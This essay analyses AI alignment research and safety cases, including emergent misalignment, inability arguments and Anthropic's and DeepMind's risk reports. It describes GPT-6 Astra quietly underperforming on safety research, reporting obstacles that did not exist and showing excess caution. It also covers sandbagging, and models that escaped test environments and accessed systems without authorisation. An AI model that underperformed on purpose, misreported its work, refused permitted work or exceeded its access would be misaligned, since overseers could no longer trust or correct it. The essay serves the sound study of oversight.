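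To find the cause, they split the model's activations into features, each of which roughly corresponds to an idea. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and found many stories about villains and domination. Perhaps a model learns to imitate villains from its early training data, and later training on bad advice makes it more likely to do so. That would explain how a model trained on bad advice about brake pads could end up suggesting bank robbery.

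Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the competing explanations have been tested on different models and data, which makes the explanations hard to compare. The reported rates also depend on the questions asked and on which AI judges the answers. In their own tests of eight models and 13 sets of training data, models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

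It is also debatable whether these models have bad values or have only learned to talk like someone who has them. A model that recommends robbing a bank may not want anyone to rob one. This makes no difference to a user who follows the advice, but it matters for the second premise, because a way of talking may be easier to replace than a goal the system would try to protect.

### Repairs and what they leave behind

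Emergent misalignment can be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove it from a model they had trained on insecure code. This supports the third premise, since a developer who finds the problem early may be able to fix it quickly.

But some repairs only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well on ordinary questions. It never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

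The researchers found the same pattern with code. Models trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as a computer program, the rate was 25%. Training an already misaligned model on 10,000 harmless examples worked much better, but 0.41% of its answers in that format were still misaligned.

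*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes another repair, which adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad examples during training. The bad answers then fit the instruction, so they have less effect on how the model behaves without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that this too could leave hidden misalignment, which sometimes appeared when they gave the model a harmless instruction to be truthful. A related method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which prepares the model before it sees any bad examples, cut misalignment on unrelated questions from 41% to 17%.

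In all these experiments, the researchers had introduced the misalignment themselves, so they knew where to look for it. A developer who didn't know about the poisoned fish would have no reason to ask about fishing trips. Bad values in today's models can therefore be hard to find, even though correcting them seems fairly easy.

None of these experiments tested whether the same repairs get harder as models become more capable. A better reason for starting early is that mistakes do less harm then. If a repair fails on a system that only writes recipes, the developer can try another one next week, but a system that runs a power station may cause a blackout before the developer can try again.

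### Poor work on safety research

A weak AI can also affect stronger ones through the work it does for its developers. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, staff first noticed this in August, when the model abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles. A project to test models for sabotage made no progress for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

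OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

The model's ethical doubts seem to be part of the explanation. The gap shrank as OpenAI removed certain attempts from the comparison:

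| Attempts removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those in which the model's reasoning included a decision to hold back help | 4.7 points |
| Also those in which its reasoning included any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation for the gap. Safety research can look sinister because it includes tasks such as training a model to evade monitors, and telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to obstruct safety research, but it can't rule out motives that never appeared in the model's reasoning.

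The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets scores for its attempts. One of the scoring systems tended to give higher scores for quietly holding back than for refusing openly or doing the whole job. OpenAI also suspected a particular set of training examples. The gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted the effect of those examples from the finished model, but further experiments didn't show that those examples alone could explain it.

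People disagree about how bad this is. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi warns that an AI that sabotages safety research could pass its misalignment on to its successors. He quotes roon, an OpenAI employee who thinks the model was just uncomfortable with some of the tasks, and the researcher Neel Nanda, who replies that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. Nanda's argument is stronger. An employee may have good reasons to object to a project, but he shouldn't pretend to work on it while inventing technical problems.

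The finding is useful evidence for the second premise because the model didn't need to be malevolent, or to have any plan for the future. If a safety project would normally take twelve months, and an AI did all the work at 10/16 of its usual rate, the project would take about nineteen:

12 × 16/10 = 19.2 months.

Meanwhile, developers might release a stronger model without the safety method they were waiting for. This calculation overstates the current problem, since people do some of the work and can switch to another model. In everyday use at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning included a decision to withhold help without telling the user in only 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so the true rate may be higher.

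### The case for waiting

One argument for leaving values for later is that developers keep replacing their models. If next year's model will have a new base model and new training, correcting the values of this year's model may have little lasting benefit. A new base model would also weaken subliminal learning, at least when student models learn from a teacher model's finished answers.

Behaviour changes a lot from one model to the next. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra did worse work on safety research, a fault Sol had not shown. Even a perfect understanding of Sol's values would not have let anyone predict how Astra would behave.

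Still, the fault in Sol may not have disappeared by itself. OpenAI built that test after some of its earlier models escaped a testing environment and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and strengthened its security. OpenAI's figures don't show why Astra did better, but studying the failures of weaker models may have helped.

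Retraining also doesn't always start from nothing. Developers can build several models from one base model, and earlier training can affect how a model responds to later training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before training on bad examples partly predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Askin and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small model trained on an artificial language, in which they labelled one kind of answer "misaligned". When they raised the share of such answers in the model's early training from about a third to 100%, the effects of later bad training on the hardest task spread about twice as far. The change made little difference on the easiest task.

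Another objection is that people will have better tools later, including more capable AI to help them. Suppose an hour of research on values will be three times as productive in five years, but has only a 20% chance of producing results before someone builds a dangerous system. An hour now is then the better choice if its results have more than a 60% chance of still being useful, because

3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

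Someone who expects plenty of warning will put the 20% much higher and may reasonably prefer to wait for better tools. But if everyone waits, nobody will do the early research that produces those tools.

This objection is strongest against work that improves only one model. Suppose a company spends six months making a chatbot slightly kinder and then retires it. Users benefit for a while, but the work may have little lasting value. If the company instead spends those six months finding out why training made the chatbot unkind, it can use the answer when it trains the next one.

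## How far safety can rest on what an AI cannot do

A company that puts off work on a model's values still needs a reason to think the model is safe to release. The usual reason has been that the model couldn't cause a disaster even if it tried. This inability argument is the closest thing in AI safety practice to the view that only capable agents need good values.

Developers can set out the argument in a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) borrows the idea from the UK Ministry of Defence, which defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

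### The argument step by step

Suppose a company wants to show that its new model couldn't black out a country's power grid. It might argue like this:

1. It names the harm, a blackout that lasts for days.
2. It lists the abilities that causing one would take, such as finding unknown flaws in the grid's software.
3. It tests the model on tasks that need those abilities but hurt nobody, such as finding flaws in a copy of the software on an isolated computer.
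4. The model fails, so the company concludes that it couldn't cause the blackout.

*Safety Cases* (2024) gives a stricter version. A red team, whose members think like attackers, works out how the model or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. The team then designs "proxy tasks" that any system able to carry out those plans should be able to do. The model has to fail these tasks even after extra training to help it succeed. The developer must also show that such training reliably brings out the model's full ability, and that the model won't pick up the missing skills during use. The red team has to be about as good at thinking of dangerous plans as the users and the model are.

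That last condition gets harder to meet as models improve, because a red team may not think of every plan that a better planner would. If it overlooks one, it will test for the wrong abilities.

A company can also argue that a capable model lacks the access it would need to cause harm, but that argument holds only until somebody grants the access.

The inability argument is appealing because it requires no knowledge of the model's values. If a model can't cause a blackout, it won't cause one even if it hates people or its user is a terrorist. Values are also hard to test, as shown by the model that misbehaved only when someone mentioned fishing. A test of ability, by contrast, seems to give a clear result.

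*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses an inability argument, which claims that a system is too weak to cause serious harm, to illustrate what an early safety case might look like. The paper divides this claim into several "red lines", each a capability that the system must not have. It doesn't claim that such a case would be good enough, even for near-future systems.

### Two ways to be unable

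*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) described Google DeepMind's plan to prevent harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. The researchers thought inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it is not capable of causing such harm, suited the models of the time, but warned that they "may stop applying soon".

Shah and colleagues discuss two forms of the argument that an AI is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. One form examines each route to harm separately. For example, if a model isn't good enough at hacking to help a skilled criminal do serious damage, it probably couldn't do that damage by itself either, whatever its values. A company can therefore reuse the tests it designed to check whether the model could help criminals. Shah and colleagues think this makes a solid case for safety on any route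 it covers, but somebody has to design a test for every route.

The other form is about scheming, or hiding bad aims until there is a chance to act on them, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. If a model lacks an ability that scheming requires, such as understanding its situation, the company doesn't have to imagine every kind of damage a schemer might do. But models will probably acquire these general abilities before the skills for any particular catastrophe. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers will ultimately have to combine the scheming argument with tests for particular harms. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) had already separated the two arguments, as "scheming inability" and "harm inability".

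Once a model can both scheme and do serious harm, Shah and colleagues would turn to control, which means monitoring and restricting the model so that it can't do the harm even if it is misaligned. Control still doesn't depend on the model's values, because it removes the opportunity to do harm. They expect control to be insufficient for very capable systems too. The remaining arguments are about values, and appeal to what training rewards or to what goes on inside the model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes a similar progression, in which the final kind of safety case has to show that a system won't do terrible things "despite being able to do so".

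### A scheming case under review

In 2025, Google DeepMind also published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues put about four months of work into checking it, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The argument's first premise is that a misaligned model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

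The reviewers disputed the first premise by citing two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. The people involved had access to an important system, and the ordinary checks failed.

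The Knight example is the weaker of the two. DeepMind's case hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold at a billion dollars, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight lost less than half a billion dollars. But the reviewers cite an estimate that CrowdStrike's update cost the United Kingdom alone two billion dollars or more. A saboteur in the same job could presumably have done as much damage once, even if everyone knew within hours who was responsible. Stealth helps an agent avoid punishment or try again, but a single attempt may be enough to cause severe harm.

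The second premise rests on tests. Barrett and colleagues judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model was less stealthy than the best humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that this was true in actual use. They reached the same judgment about the model's awareness of its situation.

Some abilities that would undermine the case, such as a model's awareness of its situation, also make the model a better assistant, so DeepMind has a reason to develop them. The reviewers therefore want such a case to state what evidence would invalidate it.

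Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing a clear argument that others could challenge, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research. Holding the argument to the standards of aviation is a little harsh if it was only research, but a company that relied on it would need better evidence.

### When a failed test proves little

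A model can fail a test that it has the ability to pass, sometimes because the testers made a mistake. Anthropic's page on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's rules for managing severe risks, includes a 2024 review of its tests. Some had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models' abilities by much.

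A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A model with dangerous aims might have a reason to look weak if weak models get fewer restrictions. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which some models could already underperform on purpose when a simple test gave them a reason to. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research also suggests that poor results don't always reflect poor ability.

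The inability argument can therefore depend on the very values it was supposed to let us ignore. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it doesn't, it will certainly fail the test. If it does and makes an effort, it will fail only 5% of the time. After a failure, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 2%.

Now suppose that a model with the ability might sandbag, and that it would then fail 90% of the time.

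| Chance that a capable model would sandbag | Chance that it has the ability despite failing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% |

The numbers are invented, but the model has failed the same test in every row. A developer needs to know something about the model's values to tell which row applies.

Developers can make the argument less dependent on values. Shah and colleagues think a model that deliberately underperforms would find it much harder to resist training on examples of good work than some other methods of bringing out its abilities. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a strong model to imitate a weaker one unless it saw a password. Training on expert examples often brought the hidden ability back, even without the password. This is encouraging, but researchers had taught the model to underperform, and it may not have had any aim to protect. Developers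 can also compare each model with its predecessors, since a sudden drop in a skill that had been improving steadily would look suspicious.

Very weak models are easier to judge because they can't sandbag well. Sandbagging well requires a model to recognise the test and fail it believably, and a system that can barely hold a conversation can do neither. So the inability argument is most reliable for weak models, which are already the least worrying to people.

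### Anthropic's first reports

Anthropic's published assessments show how its safety reasoning has changed. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began, might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

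Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" both that the model had no consistent and coherent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complicated sabotage without someone noticing. Their argument therefore relied about equally on the model's values and its inability. They didn't think these two points were enough, so they also examined the main routes to sabotage one by one. Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI models, accepted the overall rating but questioned some of the reasoning.

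Two moderately good reasons can add up to a strong one. If each had an 80% chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

The claim that a model has no dangerous goals and the claim that it lacks the skill to commit sabotage may not be independent. A model with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide its skill at sabotage, so if the first claim were wrong, the second would be more likely to be wrong too.

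In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave the newer Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating, very low but not negligible. The case now had four main claims:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals.
2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
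4. Its limited ability to reason in secret and to carry out long, complex plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring.

The first two claims are about values and the last two about inability. But Anthropic treats the model's goals as central, because a model without dangerous goals probably isn't resisting attempts to study or restrain it, which makes everything else easier to check. The third claim concerns the model's ability to deceive its examiners rather than its ability to do damage, and the second claim gives little assurance without it.

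Suppose there is a 5% chance that training has given a model dangerous goals. If it has no such goals, the tests will find nothing. If it has them, the tests will still find nothing with probability h, the chance that it manages to hide them. After a clean result, the chance that it has dangerous goals is

0.05h / (0.05h + 0.95).

If h is 10%, the risk is about 0.5%, a tenth of what it was before the tests. If h is 90%, the risk is about 4.5%, so the tests have barely reduced it. This report therefore relied more on the AI's values than the pilot did, but its evidence about those values depended on something the AI could not do.

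Some of that evidence came from attempts to create misaligned models on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic found that models they had taught to lie about certain facts usually admitted it when pressed. Another model they had given a hidden objective readily confessed it until they trained it intensively not to. If coherent, secretive misalignment is hard to produce deliberately, it probably won't arise from a small mistake in training. Anthropic notes that most of these experiments used less capable models than Opus 4.6, so they may be weaker evidence of what a stronger model would do.

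### Different harms, different reasons

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic relied on the model's inability to cause harm more for some dangers than for others. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it relied mainly on inability, judging that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give experts or novices enough help to make them. It called this risk low, with substantial uncertainty. For known kinds, it relied on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous conversations, because the model knew a great deal of biology and chemistry.

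The malice in these cases would come from a user, so the model's values matter only if they make it refuse. A company would be unwise to rely on the model to refuse every time when a city's safety is at stake.

For automated research, Anthropic again relied largely on inability, since it thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all the work by itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how weak the evidence for this had become. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer reveal its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that it couldn't easily replace junior researchers. The staff may well have been right, since they worked with the model every day. But an inability argument is supposed to be attractive because ability is easier to measure than values, and here Anthropic judged ability mainly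 from staff opinion.

### What METR accepted and doubted

METR also reviewed the sabotage report, in March 2026, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the tests for bad values. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected there might be more. It found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

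METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is a third kind of evidence, besides tests of values and ability. A clean record may mean that a model has good values, is too weak to do harm, or hasn't had an opportunity. Which of these is true might not matter for judging next month's risk, as long as nothing changes.

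A clean record is weaker evidence of safety if the model could be waiting for a better chance to misbehave. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle behave well for months because it couldn't risk getting caught. It considers this very unlikely in current models, because it would expect earlier models to have tried something similar and failed. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the new model being fairly similar to the old ones. Anthropic warns that this kind of argument can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe.

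### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had described the alignment risk of two further models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as "low" instead of "very low". Less than two months later, Anthropic concluded that the risk was "low".

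A series of accidents happened in between, during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the model was meant to have internet access. In every case the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could see what they were able to do. The tests, which were meant to find out whether the models were dangerous, gave them the opportunity to take these unauthorised actions.

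Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations. Anthropic confirmed this when it released Claude Fable 5.1, writing that it now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment problems as "low rather than very low". It cited its August Risk Report and said the incidents had made it less certain.

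The August report's first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning or acting in ways that monitors wouldn't pick up. Later claims concern values, including that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts many of these later claims would fail if the first were false. The argument therefore relies more on inability than it did in February, but mostly on a different inability. The pilot relied partly on Opus 4 being bad at complicated sabotage. By August, the main reassurance was that somebody would probably notice if a model had bad values.

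thezvi thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but he isn't impressed by the evidence. It comes largely from tests, and a model with strong covert abilities might also be good at recognising tests. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice. According to him, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. This seems to me the more serious objection, because a model doesn't need any talent for secrecy if nobody is looking.

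On thezvi's reading, the report's separate claims would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it was unsure of its own reasoning. If so, the rating changed because Anthropic was less confident that it could rule out a dangerous goal, not because it had found one. That loss of confidence is a good reason to raise an estimate of risk.

He also objects that the report concentrates on intentional harm and leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. In February, Anthropic had listed innocent mistakes in important work among the possible causes of sabotage. The omission matters because a model with neither the ability nor a motive to scheme can still release a faulty update like CrowdStrike's.

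### What the rules measure

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice lists "model propensities" and "model affordances" separately from "model capabilities", so a company that follows it can't assume that a low score on a hacking test shows whether its model tends to deceive people. But a sound argument that the model is unable to cause a particular harm would make its propensities irrelevant to that harm. The list matters most for harms that the model can already cause or where its ability is hard to measure.

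Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. In 2025, one threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. A later version of the policy describes a model that could achieve in one year what would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress.

Anthropic had to make a full case about misalignment, including evidence on the model's values, only after a model crossed such a threshold, under the version in force when Bowman and colleagues wrote their pilot report. Starting with the most capable models makes sense for the same reason as starting with the head of state, but the rule works only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

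In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold for automating junior research, but wrote that confidently ruling out that capability was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to depend on those judgements alone.

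Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company must now publish a risk report every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. The thresholds remain. In May, Anthropic revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons. thezvi expects that if a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading developer would change the threshold or find a way around it. Regular reports are some protection against this because they are due whether or not anyone thinks a model has crossed a threshold.
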